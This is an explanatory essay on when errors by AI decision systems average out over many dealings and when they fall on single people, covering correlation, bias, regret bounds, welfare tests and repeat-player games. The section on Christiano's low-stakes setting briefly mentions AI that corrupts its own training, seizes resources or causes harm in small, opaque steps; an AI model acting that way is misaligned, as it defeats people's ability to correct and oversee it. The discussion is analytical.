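# When AI errors average out over repeated dealings and when they fall on one person

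## What it takes for errors to average out

Banks, shops, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make large numbers of decisions, such as which invoice to pay, which transaction to block and which applicant to turn down. Every system gets some share of these decisions wrong. This error rate is an obvious way to compare systems, but it doesn't show who bears the errors. A firm that deals with a system thousands of times a year may lose a small, steady amount of money to its errors, while a person it judges once may lose a home to one of them. People disagree about how much this difference should matter. Some would judge a system by its average results, some count on repeated dealings to correct it, and others want protection for each person an error may harm. The disagreement rests on some elementary probability about when errors average out.

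Suppose a wholesaler's AI system issues 10,000 invoices a year and gets 1% of them wrong, with each error costing the wholesaler $100. The wholesaler loses about $10,000 a year, which it can build into its prices, and it hardly matters whether there are 90 errors in a given year or 110. Suppose also that a benefits agency's system reviews 10,000 claimants a year and wrongly cuts off the income of 1% of them. This system is as accurate as the wholesaler's, and its yearly number of errors is as steady. But the bearer of the loss, meaning the person or organisation that suffers when a decision is wrong, is the claimant. About 100 claimants lose their whole income and the rest lose nothing, so the loss isn't spread across claimants the way the wholesaler's is spread across its invoices.

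The wholesaler's errors are pooled because the losses spread over many dealings. Each of the agency's errors is concentrated because the whole loss falls on one person, who has no later dealings or shared fund to offset it.

### The arithmetic of an average

The expected loss on a dealing is the size of the loss times its probability, here $100 × 0.01, or $1. Repetition does not reduce it, so the wholesaler's expected loss is still $1 on the ten-thousandth invoice.

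Repetition can shrink the spread around that figure. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value, or by its square root, the standard deviation, which here is in dollars. For a single invoice, the standard deviation, s, is $100 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $9.95. That is large next to the expected loss of $1 because the actual loss on an invoice is either $0 or $100.

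If the errors are independent, so that one wrong invoice gives no clue about the next, the average loss over n dealings has a variance of s²/n. Errors that tend to arrive together need one more quantity, the correlation r, which runs from 0 for independent losses to 1 for losses that always coincide. The sum of n losses contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) cross-terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives:

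**variance of the average loss = s²[(1 − r)/n + r]**

The first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero as n grows. The second does not contain n, so more dealings will not remove it.

With 10,000 invoices and r = 0, the standard deviation of the average loss is about $0.10, so the wholesaler can be fairly sure of losing an average of between $0.80 and $1.20 per invoice. If r is 0.05 instead, the standard deviation is about $2.23, more than twice the expected loss. The same spread would come from n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent invoices, or about 20 in this case. A million invoices would also be equivalent to about 20 independent ones, because this number can never exceed 1/r.

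Even a correlation as small as 0.05 can make the wholesaler's losses vary widely from year to year. Suppose the system gets about 0.5% of invoices wrong in nineteen years out of twenty, and in the twentieth a faulty update raises the rate to about 10.7%. The long-run error rate is still roughly 1% and the correlation is about 0.05, but errors cost the wholesaler about $5,000 in most years and about $107,000 in the year of the faulty update.

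Medical trials face this problem because patients of the same practice resemble one another. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, a BMJ article, describes a trial with 50 referrals from each practice and a correlation within practices of only 0.019. The trial needs almost twice as many patients as one that assigns patients individually. The same formula applies when several AI models judge one question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by running five other models with two styles of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

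### Adding risks and sharing them

Taking a risk many times does not necessarily make it safe, even when an overall loss becomes very unlikely. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, described offering some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. Over a hundred tosses he would come out ahead if he won at least 34, and the chance of that is above 99%.

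Samuelson called this a fallacy of large numbers. His colleague had considered the probability of losing but ignored the amount he could lose, which had grown from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson's theorem concerns people who maximise expected utility, weighing each outcome by its probability and by how much it would matter to them. Suppose such a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could bring about. Then, however the first 99 tosses turn out, the hundredth lowers their expected utility. A hundred tosses are therefore worse than 99, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to the single toss, which they would refuse.

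What the colleague should have asked for, in Samuelson's view, was a hundred bets of $1 against $2.

| | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Worst loss | Chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, $100 against $200 | $50 | $150 | $100 | 50% |
| A hundred bets of that size | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 | under 1% |
| A hundred bets, $1 against $2 | $50 | $15 | $100 | under 1% |

The small bets have the same expected gain and worst possible loss as the single toss, but a tenth of the spread. Samuelson made the same point about marine insurance. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles what it could lose. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the most each owner can lose stays the same and becomes less likely. Splitting helps even with a single risk. Cozzolino, in *Introduction to Reprints of Risk and Uncertainty*, written for actuaries, notes that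 variance is proportional to the square of the share someone holds, so an owner who sells half of a risk keeps a quarter of the variance.

The claimants could do the same, at least in principle. Suppose each wrong decision costs a claimant $1,000. If all 10,000 paid $10 into a fund, it could cover the losses of the hundred who suffer an error. Each member would swap a 1% chance of losing $1,000 for a cost of $10, give or take about $1, though the system would be no more accurate. The $1 margin assumes that errors are independent. With r = 0.05, it rises to about $22, and the fund would run out of money in a bad year. Someone would also have to identify which claimants to pay.

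The wholesaler, by contrast, is adding risks. Each new invoice widens the range of its total loss, whose standard deviation rises from $9.95 for one invoice to about $995 for 10,000. The loss becomes steadier only as a proportion of turnover. This doesn't harm the wholesaler, because it would readily accept the risk on any single invoice.

Economists have argued over how widely the theorem applies. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence of bets may be worth taking if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher incomes and a loss at lower ones is not infinitely bad. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, discusses later work by Nielsen, Hellwig and Ross, who found conditions under which someone could sensibly refuse one bet but accept many. Tversky and Bar-Hillel had also produced counterexamples, using people whose attitude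 to money changes abruptly at one level of wealth. Whelan makes the more usual assumption that people mind a given risk less as they grow richer. He reaches a stricter conclusion than Samuelson's, that the wealth a person needs before accepting a batch of favourable bets rises with the size of the batch. In one of his calculations, a fairly cautious person needs $401 to accept a single bet that wins $200 or loses $100, and $1,103 to accept eleven of them.

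Much of that rise comes from the danger of ruin. Eleven losses cost $1,100, and Whelan allows only gambles that leave the bettor with at least $1. This restriction makes the figures less informative about bets in general, but it suits errors well, because someone with $500 who suffers a run of early losses drops out before later wins can offset them.

### Random error and bias

The errors so far have all turned a correct decision into a loss, but many errors can go either way. An invoicing system might be as likely to charge $10 too much as $10 too little, in which case the wholesaler's average error over 10,000 independent invoices will usually be within 20 cents of zero. If the system also undercharges by 50 cents on every invoice, the random errors still average out, but the 50-cent loss per invoice remains. The wholesaler ends the year about $5,000 short, and with ten times as many invoices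 it would be about $50,000 short.

The scatter is random error, or noise, and the 50 cents is bias. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots land close together but off to the side, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots land all over the target, with the bullseye roughly in the middle. Averaging many of the scattered team's shots gives a point close to the bullseye, but averaging the first team's shots still gives a point off to the side.

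A shortfall of 50 cents is easy to see against a standard deviation of 10 cents, so a wholesaler that compares its invoices with its price list can discover the bias and correct it. A customer who sees a single invoice cannot tell a bias from bad luck.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the standard breakdown of error into squared bias plus variance to measure both in AI models. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to each question in a set of hard science problems and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is impractical for an AI system acting in the world, where actions usually can't be undone and retried.

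The second catch matters more for the claimants. Averaging 32 answers to one question improves the answer to that question, but giving 32 people one answer each doesn't improve any of those answers. Mishra (2022), reviewing the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, summarizes its position that noise in separate decisions adds up rather than cancelling. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, Sunstein described a hospital where some doctors are too optimistic and send sick patients home, while others are too pessimistic and order needless tests. The hospital might look well calibrated on average, but the patients sent home are still sick and the others are still billed for the tests. Overcharges and undercharges cancel for the wholesaler only because they land in the same account, so they don't cancel for its customers, who have separate accounts.

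A fixed scoring formula gives the same judgment every time, but the output of an agent built on a language model can vary from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony argued roughly that algorithms remove noise, though their training may build in a systematic bias. That is less true of these agents than of fixed formulas.

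They also point out that an accuracy score cannot distinguish a system that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks from one that fails unpredictably at the same rate. They consider the fixed set better because an operator can hand those tasks to people. But it may be much worse for the people affected by the errors. Suppose the benefits agency reviews all its claimants every month, making 120,000 decisions and 1,200 errors a year. If the errors are random, about 1,140 claimants lose their income at some point in the year, nearly all of them for a single month. If the system always gets the same 1% of files wrong, a hundred claimants lose their income for the whole year. Repeated reviews don't average out the errors for those hundred people, who will keep losing their income unless the operator spots the pattern and acts on it.

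### Four conditions

For errors to average out, then, four things have to hold:

- The bearer has many dealings, or shares losses with others.
- The losses are only weakly correlated.
- Each loss is small against the bearer's means.
- A later payment or decision can make the harm good.

Of the four conditions, only the correlation between errors depends much on how the AI system works. The other three depend mainly on whom the decision affects, so the same system can meet the conditions for the agency that runs it but not for the people it evaluates. Each condition can also fail while the other three hold.

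A traveller whom a hotel's pricing system overcharges by $100, on the one night she ever spends there, has too few dealings. She can afford the loss, the hotel could refund it, and the mistake has no connection with any other. Still, she has paid $100 for errors that cost the average guest $1. This is unfair and hardly a disaster, and a good many errors that fall on one-time parties are of this sort. (A regular guest could also threaten to take her custom elsewhere, but that protection works by pressure and owes nothing to averaging.)

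The wholesaler loses $107,000 in the year of the faulty update, even though it has plenty of dealings, each loss is trivial, and money can make up for every one, because the errors are correlated. Sharing losses also fails when errors are correlated. If an update hit 10.7% of the claimants, their fund would have $100,000 to meet claims of over $1 million. Insurers face the same problem when one fault produces many claims.

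Even independent errors can fail to average out if a single one is large enough. Suppose the wholesaler's expected loss is still $1 per invoice, but it comes from a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million instead of a 1% chance of losing $100. Over 10,000 invoices, the firm has about a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of a loss that may put it out of business. The standard deviation of its average loss is now $10, a hundred times what it was, because 10,000 invoices are far too few for such rare errors to average out. Rabanser and colleagues observe that safety-critical industries therefore assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences, and that aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

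Whether harm can be repaired is the hardest of the four conditions to put into a formula, because adding up losses and dividing by n already assumes that gains can offset losses. That works for money, where a gain on Tuesday offsets a loss on Monday. Suppose a clinic's AI system sends out a patient's records correctly several hundred times, but once sends a diagnosis to her employer. She may lose no money, and the error may be pure chance, but the correct messages don't make her employer forget the diagnosis. The claimant can be even worse off, since she may fail all four conditions at once. A single decision takes away her whole income, the flaw behind it may be cutting off others at the same time, and if she loses her flat while she appeals, the back pay won't return it to her.

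## The case for judging an AI system by its average performance

The agency needs an average to know how many people are in the same position as the claimant who loses her flat, even though her case seems a good reason to distrust averages. Suppose its caseworkers wrongly cut off 3% of claimants, about 300 people a year, and the AI system that replaces them wrongly cuts off 1%, about 100 people. If the agency scrapped the system because of those 100 people, it would go back to harming 300. A claimant who can't know in advance whether her own file will be among the errors has good reason to prefer the 1% chance.

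That argument compares two fixed error rates. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning language models (getting them to try to do what people want), has made a further argument for systems that keep learning. It applies in what he calls a low-stakes setting, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. In that setting, only the system's average behavior matters, over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

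Losses stay small mainly because developers can retrain the system. Suppose a new sales tax comes in, and the wholesaler's system gets 20% of invoices wrong until its developers retrain it 200 invoices later. The firm suffers about 40 errors and loses $4,000. Even if all 200 invoices had been wrong, it would have lost only $20,000. Without retraining, the developers would have had to foresee the tax, and every other change in the firm's business, before they released the system. Christiano told Daniel Filan, in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, that a system in this position can do bad things for a while when it encounters unfamiliar cases, but its developers eventually add those cases to its training.

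The low-stakes condition concerns the world the system works in. Nothing the system does may cause serious, lasting damage before people can retrain it, which rules out an AI that can corrupt its own training or quickly seize resources. Christiano doesn't think all of AI is like this. He told Filan that he was setting aside high-stakes decisions and "fast acting catastrophes" in order to work on an easier problem first. (Learning when a single error may be irreparable takes different methods.)

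### How large the shortfall can get

In 2021 Christiano also put the idea in mathematical form, using three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can matter. It is the largest gap in expected value between two outputs the system might give, assuming that it decides well ever after.
- k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.
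- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is to limit how far the system's results fall short of an aligned system's. Learning theorists call the total shortfall regret, and here it should be of order **ρk√T**. "Of order" means that the limit may be some fixed multiple of ρk√T. The examples below set that multiple at 1.

The formula comes from imagining a run in which an aligned system makes all T decisions, then replacing those decisions one at a time, in order, with the ones the real system made. Each replacement lowers performance by at most ρ, and after T replacements the imaginary run has become the real one. The regret is therefore the sum of T separate shortfalls, one per decision, so developers can treat the problem as an ordinary learning problem with a score for each decision.

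The square root comes from choosing how far to adjust the system after each case. Large adjustments correct a poor start quickly but make the system overreact to every unusual case later, and small ones do the reverse. With adjustments of size η, the poor start adds a loss proportional to 1/η and the overreaction adds one proportional to ηT. The sum is smallest when η is proportional to 1/√T, and both losses are then proportional to √T.

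For the wholesaler, ρ is $100.

| Retraining delay (k) | Invoices (T) | Limit on total shortfall | Limit per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $10 |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | $100,000,000 | $1 |

With a hundred times as many invoices, the limit on the total loss rises tenfold and the limit per invoice falls to a tenth, so average performance eventually matters most. But a firm with a delay of 100 gets nothing from the guarantee over its first 10,000 invoices, because the limit is then $100 per invoice, which is what it would lose if every invoice were wrong. It needs a hundred million invoices to reach the limit per invoice that a firm with a delay of one reaches after 10,000. These are worst cases, and actual losses may be far smaller, but they suggest that a firm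 in a low-stakes setting should focus on correcting faults quickly.

Staff also don't have to check every decision. Suppose the delay is one and they check a random tenth of a million invoices. The limit for those 100,000 is $100 × √100,000, or about $31,600. Because the sample is random, the expected shortfall on all million is at most ten times that, or about 32 cents an invoice, compared with 10 cents if staff checked them all. For a large firm, accepting the higher limit could well be cheaper than checking the other 900,000.

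Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for convex losses, whose graphs are bowl-shaped, so that a learner who keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. The neural networks behind modern AI systems have losses that are not convex, and for them Christiano offers a conjecture. His main argument is that training's failure to find the best possible network handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training could find. He thought the experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this, and said he would change his mind if other experiments were not.

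That standard of comparison is open to question. An agency deciding whether to use an AI system needs to know how it compares with the caseworkers, and a system can be nearly as good as the best one training could find and still do worse than they did. The agency also has to recognise errors before anyone can train the system on them. It may find out years later, or never, that a claimant it cut off was entitled to the money. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, and settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can know at the time.

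### Small decisions that add up

Christiano doesn't think low-stakes settings are safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, AI systems could do enormous damage if people couldn't understand what the pieces were for. In the interview with Filan, he compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates come to nothing and who can never work out whom to hold accountable.

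Retraining doesn't help with this, because it only corrects what people recognise as wrong. If the benefits agency scores its system by the money it saves, every wrongful termination will count as a success, and more data will make the system better at wrongly terminating benefits. The formula assumes that developers have found a good way to score decisions. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting to isolate that problem, which he considers the main difficulty.

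A critic of Christiano's wider approach raised another difficulty in an online discussion with him. Someone who splits a large task into many small decisions can tolerate a few bad ones if they are random and independent, for instance by letting several copies of the system vote. But if the system has a mistaken picture of the world, its errors will probably be correlated. The critic added that how much harm a mistake does often depends on what other mistakes have been made. One mistyped character can break a working program, but a second one makes no difference once the program is broken.

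This objection has less force against the formula than against the averaging in a simple run of invoices. Regret limits of the kind proved for convex losses hold for any sequence of cases, even if errors arrive in clumps, and the formula already allows for k decisions in a row going wrong. But clumped errors can require a larger ρ. Suppose a batch of 200 wrong invoices would bankrupt a firm worth $10 million. The shortfalls on the 200 decisions then have to add up to $10 million, so at least one must be $50,000 or more, and ρ cannot be $100. With ρ at $50,000 and a delay of 200, the limit for a million invoices is $10 billion, or 1,000 times what the firm is worth. The firm therefore needs to estimate what a whole batch of errors would cost before calling its invoicing low-stakes.

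### A thousand people sending the same message

A company whose AI system talks to millions of people can average over them without waiting for a long run of decisions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the intended values and behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and propose an exercise of this kind for it. They imagine 1,000 users who each ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may mean harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find elsewhere, so Claude can reasonably explain what not to mix and why. They want Claude to be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making such gases at home.

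Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because so many people with different purposes write to it. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the help to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because those people could do little harm or because the others would benefit greatly.

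Rough arithmetic shows why the thresholds differ so much. If an answer is worth $5 to each honest user and one user in 1,000 will misuse it, the other 999 gain about $5,000 in total, so answering is worthwhile only if the misuse does less damage than that. If one user in a million will misuse it, the limit rises to about $5 million. A release of poison gas in a crowded building could do far more damage than that. Someone who judges by averages can therefore account for rare disasters if they estimate the damage realistically.

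The exercise also shows how caution can do harm. A refusal may let down hundreds of people with good reasons for asking, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. They think the same way of thinking can help with users who break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, which is a small-scale version of Christiano's worry.

Askell and colleagues don't rely only on the average, though. They want Claude to weigh a possible harm by its probability, its severity, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. These factors can conflict when an error falls on one person. A single claimant's loss counts for less because it affects only her, but she may be vulnerable and the loss may be irreversible. Askell and colleagues give no formula for combining the factors. They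 also set a few absolute limits on what Claude may do, because they think firm rules make most sense where errors would be very serious.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and expects to revise it. In late November, the opening on its website was the same apart from trivial changes of wording.

### Whether losers today win tomorrow

Welfare economists have argued about averages for much longer, because almost every public policy leaves somebody worse off. In the 1930s Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test. A policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. In a 1941 passage quoted in DeMartino's *Harming Irreparably*, Hicks called a change that passes "an unequivocal improvement".

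According to a summary of the debate that Ken Hanly reposted to a mailing list, Hicks defended the test in 1941 by arguing that losers who are never compensated might still benefit in the long run if society applied it consistently. A factory worker might lose his job because of a free-trade agreement, for example, but cheaper goods, a new railway and a better hospital could more than make up for it over his lifetime.

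Zerbe and Scott give a modern version of this argument in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*. They judge a whole portfolio of projects together, and argue that each person's net gain will approach the average as the number of projects grows. The average is positive because every project's benefits exceed its costs. The argument requires every person to be equally likely to gain or lose from each project. Zerbe and Scott acknowledge that real projects don't meet this condition, because of progressive taxes, political patronage and agencies captured by special interests.

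Zerbe and Scott tested the idea by simulating portfolios of up to 100 projects. They chose each project's beneficiaries at random but divided its costs according to the US income tax burden. About 90% of people came out ahead once a portfolio had around 20 projects. Adding more made little difference because the same top tenth of taxpayers bore about 70% of the costs every time. The people who keep losing in this model have high incomes, but the arithmetic doesn't require that.

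Even when errors fall on different people over time, it can take decades for nearly everyone to come out ahead. Suppose the benefits agency introduces monthly AI reviews that speed up payments. The faster payments are worth $20 a month to every claimant, but each review has a 1% chance of wrongly costing a claimant $1,000, so the average claimant gains $10 a month. If the errors are random and independent, about 11% of claimants are worse off after a year. After ten years it takes three errors to cancel a claimant's gains, but about 12% are still worse off. The share is below 1% after fifty years, when few of them will still be claiming. If the errors hit the same hundred people every month, those people never catch up, though the average gain is still $10.

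The long-run argument also assumes that later gains can make up for a loss. DeMartino regards the argument as the best defence of the Kaldor–Hicks test, but disputes this assumption. Economists who use the test usually assume that people's preferences are continuous, so that a finite amount of one good, such as money, can always offset the loss of another. If so, every harm is reparable by definition. DeMartino's main concern is the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, whose harms in some cases included higher mortality. Economic growth can't compensate the people who died, so the long-run argument doesn't cover their losses, however many good policies follow.

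### Whose stakes are low

The same problem affects the low-stakes argument, though this is an inference from Christiano's definition, not his own claim. His ρ measures how much a decision matters in total to everyone it affects. Suppose the agency pays each of its 10,000 claimants $1,000 a month, or $120 million a year in all. A wrong decision that costs one claimant a month's income is less than a hundred-thousandth of that annual total. If she is evicted as a result, and the agency values the harm at $100,000, it is still less than a thousandth. By this measure, the agency could correctly call each of its decisions low-stakes, including the one that led to her eviction.

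Retraining is also of little use to her. When the inputs change and the system performs badly for a while, the total loss may be small, but somebody has to bear it. The wholesaler pays for its 40 wrong invoices and later benefits from the better system, but if the agency made 40 such errors, the data from those claimants' files would mostly protect other people. If a claimant faces only one decision, T is 1 and the limit on her shortfall is ρk, which is at least as much as she could lose on that decision.

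Someone who favours averages could reply that the agency should give more weight to losses that people can't afford. This is a good reply, and it can change the result. In the example of the monthly reviews, claimants gain $200,000 a month between them and lose $100,000, so the reviews look worthwhile. If the agency counted the loss of a month's income at more than twice its cash value, which seems reasonable when it may lead to eviction, the reviews would fail the test. Weighting does leave the answer to whoever picks the weights, however, and with enough small gains to other people a single ruin will still pass. (Some philosophers reject adding up gains and losses across people altogether.)

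Under a stricter definition, a setting would be low-stakes only if no small group of decisions matters much to any one person affected. The wholesaler's invoicing would normally still qualify, since its customers can afford an occasional overcharge, and random checks with quick retraining would be enough. The agency's reviews would not qualify, no matter how many claimants it had.

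## How repeated dealings between the same parties keep errors in check

Retraining corrects a system only if whoever runs the system has a reason to do it. A wholesaler that builds its own system has a reason, because it pays for the system's errors. If it buys the service from another company, it still pays for the errors, but the supplier pays to prevent them. The wholesaler could check every decision before it takes effect, but that would use up much of the money it hoped to save. It could instead count errors over many dealings and base the supplier's future terms on the count.

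Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, worked out when repeated dealings can keep errors in check. In his model, a principal pays an agent to do a job. The principal sees whether the job succeeds but not how much effort the agent made, and a careful agent sometimes fails through bad luck. In a single dealing, the principal has two poor options. An agent on a flat fee has no reason to make an effort, while an agent whose pay depends on success bears the risk of bad luck. Both would do better with a flat fee and honest effort, but the principal can't enforce that effort in a single dealing.

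### Review strategies

Radner's solution is a cycle, which he calls a review strategy:

- During a review period of R dealings, the principal pays the flat fee whatever the results.
- At the end, the principal counts the successes. The pass mark is the number a careful agent would expect to achieve, less a margin B for bad luck.
- An agent who passes starts another review period on the same terms. Failing leads to a penalty phase of M dealings, in which each side does only what would pay in a single dealing.
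- After the penalty phase, both return to normal terms and the count starts again from zero.

The principal also has a reason to keep to the agreement, because if it stops paying the agreed fee partway through a review, the agent drops to minimal effort for a long time. Neither side therefore needs a binding contract.

Suppose a supplier's AI system settles 200 customer disputes a quarter for a wholesaler. It gets 2% wrong if the supplier tests every update carefully and 6% wrong if the supplier is careless. The wholesaler reviews the results each quarter and fails the supplier if there are nine or more errors. A careful supplier expects four errors and is allowed eight, so its margin is four. If errors are independent, a careful supplier fails about 2% of its reviews and a careless one fails about 85%.

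| Dealings per review | Errors needed to fail | Failure rate if 2% are wrong | If 3% are wrong | If 6% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 200 | 9 | 2% | 15% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 61 | 0.1% | 47% | nearly 100% |

One dealing is not enough to tell the two suppliers apart, since even the careless one gets 94% of disputes right. Over 200 dealings, luck averages out enough for the difference in care to show.

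Suppose carelessness saves the supplier $1 per dealing, or $200 per review, and a failed review costs it $3 on each of the next 100 dealings. A careful supplier loses an average of $6 per review to penalties, while a careless one loses about $256, more than the $200 it saves. But a supplier that lets its error rate slip to 3% saves $50 and loses only about $45, which leaves it slightly better off than the careful supplier. This review therefore deters gross carelessness but not a slight drop in care.

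Longer reviews leave less room for slackness. The random scatter in the number of errors grows as √R, and Radner lets the margin grow faster than that but more slowly than R. In the table, a review ten times as long has a margin of 20, which is five times as large. An honest supplier then almost never fails, and the excess errors it could get away with shrink as a share of its dealings. The penalty phase grows in proportion to R, so failing a review remains a deterrent.

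The drawback of a long review is that any penalty comes late. At 200 disputes a quarter, a review of 2,000 takes two and a half years, and a supplier that cares little about income that far off may cut corners anyway. Radner proved that the two sides can get as close as they like to the efficient result if the review is long enough and they give enough weight to the future.

A supplier can also lose its reason to try before the review period ends. With only three errors after 195 disputes, it can get the last five wrong and still pass. If it has made nine errors by the 120th, it has already failed and has no reason to try on the other 80. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any success above the pass mark, and a longer penalty the further it falls short.

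His proof assumes that luck is independent from one dealing to the next, which is doubtful when the same model makes every decision. With a correlation of 0.05 between errors, the standard deviation of a careful supplier's error count rises from about 2 to about 6.6. Nine errors would then be ordinary bad luck, and the wholesaler would often punish a supplier that had done nothing wrong. A review, like retraining, works only if somebody notices the errors and reports them.

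### Whether to wait for the review

A wholesaler could also adjust the supplier's terms a little after every dealing instead of reviewing many results together. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, compared arrangements of this kind, in which everyone sees each result, with ones in which only the principal or a mediator sees the results and can pool them. Reviews belong to the second group. Keeping results private prevents an agent from reducing its effort once it has passed, so one might expect reviews to reach efficiency much sooner as the parties become more patient.

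Arrangements with private results have only a small advantage over those with open results. If δ is the value today of a dollar due one dealing later, 1 − δ measures impatience. When each side has a limited number of possible actions, the best arrangement with open results falls short of efficiency by an amount of order √(1 − δ). Private results can reduce this shortfall, at best, to order √[(1 − δ)/(−ln(1 − δ))]. If impatience falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the shortfall drops to a tenth with open results and to about a fourteenth with private ones. When the parties can fine-tune their actions and trade off their payoffs smoothly, pooling results doesn't speed up convergence to efficiency.

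Pooling results gives the principal a more precise measure of effort, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments. Large punishments tend to hurt both sides, whereas small adjustments can shift money from one to the other. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that these effects almost cancel. This helps a patient wholesaler, because the supplier needs prompt error reports to retrain its system, and sending them does little to weaken discipline. Their earlier work on particular games showed that withholding results can matter much more when the parties are less patient.

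### When only one side stays

Radner's two parties deal with each other indefinitely, which a hotel and its guests usually don't. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) studied a party that stays in business and meets a succession of others who each deal with it once. These short-run players always do whatever benefits them most at the moment, since they gain nothing from punishing the long-run player.

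Cooperation can survive even when a long-run player faces a newcomer in each round, provided that each newcomer knows how everyone has behaved before. It also depends on who moves first. In one example, both sides can cooperate or cheat. If the newcomer moves first, she cooperates because the long-run player would retaliate at once if she cheated. The long-run player cooperates in return so that later newcomers will trust it. If the newcomer moves last, or both move together, she cheats because she can't be punished afterwards. The long-run player expects this and cheats too. Two long-run players could cooperate under any of these orders.

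When a guest pays at booking, before the hotel has served her, its main reason to treat her well is that future guests may hear how it treated her. The hotel can still lose some of the possible gains, no matter how much it values future business. Suppose it checks a random tenth of refund claims to discourage false ones. Guests can see which claims it checked but not whether it chose them honestly, and skipping checks saves money. The hotel will be tempted to skip them unless it does worse later whenever it has checked few claims, even if that happened by chance. Fudenberg and colleagues show that such penalties lower the best result a long-run player can achieve. The loss disappears if others can verify how the player randomised, so a firm that relies on random checks has a reason to let outsiders audit the selection.

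The benefits claimant also moves first, by handing over her file. But the next claimant has to hand over hers no matter how the agency treated the last one, so the agency doesn't risk losing future business by treating claimants badly.

### Playing the odds

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter described a similar inequality in the courts, between "repeat players", such as insurers, and "one-shotters", who may go to court only once in their lives. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Kritzer and Macaulay, 1999) summarises his argument that a repeat player can aim for the best total over many cases and accept the worst possible loss in a few, because one case is seldom critical. A one-shotter cares more about the immediate outcome.

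Suppose 100 customers each have an even chance of winning $100,000 from a firm whose AI system wrongly closed their accounts. A customer who would lose her home if she got nothing may sensibly accept $30,000, although her claim is worth $50,000 on average. If all 100 accept that amount, the firm pays $3 million instead of about $5 million. It saves the difference because it can afford to lose any one case, while each customer has only one case and can't afford to lose it.

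Parties that are often in court can also influence legal rules by settling the cases most likely to set a precedent against them and fighting the ones they expect to win. A firm with a recurring error in its system could pay off the customers with the best evidence and never face a ruling on the error.

In *Repeat Player vs. One-Shotter*, Hamzehzadeh (2010) tested Galanter's theory on a sample of 226 employment cases involving Wal-Mart. The company did poorly in the decades when it was rarely in court and well once it was there often. But Wal-Mart also became much richer over those decades, so the comparison can't separate the effects of experience and money. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's essay and the research that followed it, said that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation.

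Stronger evidence comes from *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025), which studied about 5,000 disputes between investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Almost every US brokerage contract sends disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. The industry's regulator draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some names and ranks the rest. An arbitrator who favoured the industry was 50% more likely to get the case than one who favoured consumers, whereas the two sides' choices would have cancelled out if both had known the arbitrators equally well. The firms' advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the investor hired a lawyer who specialised in it.

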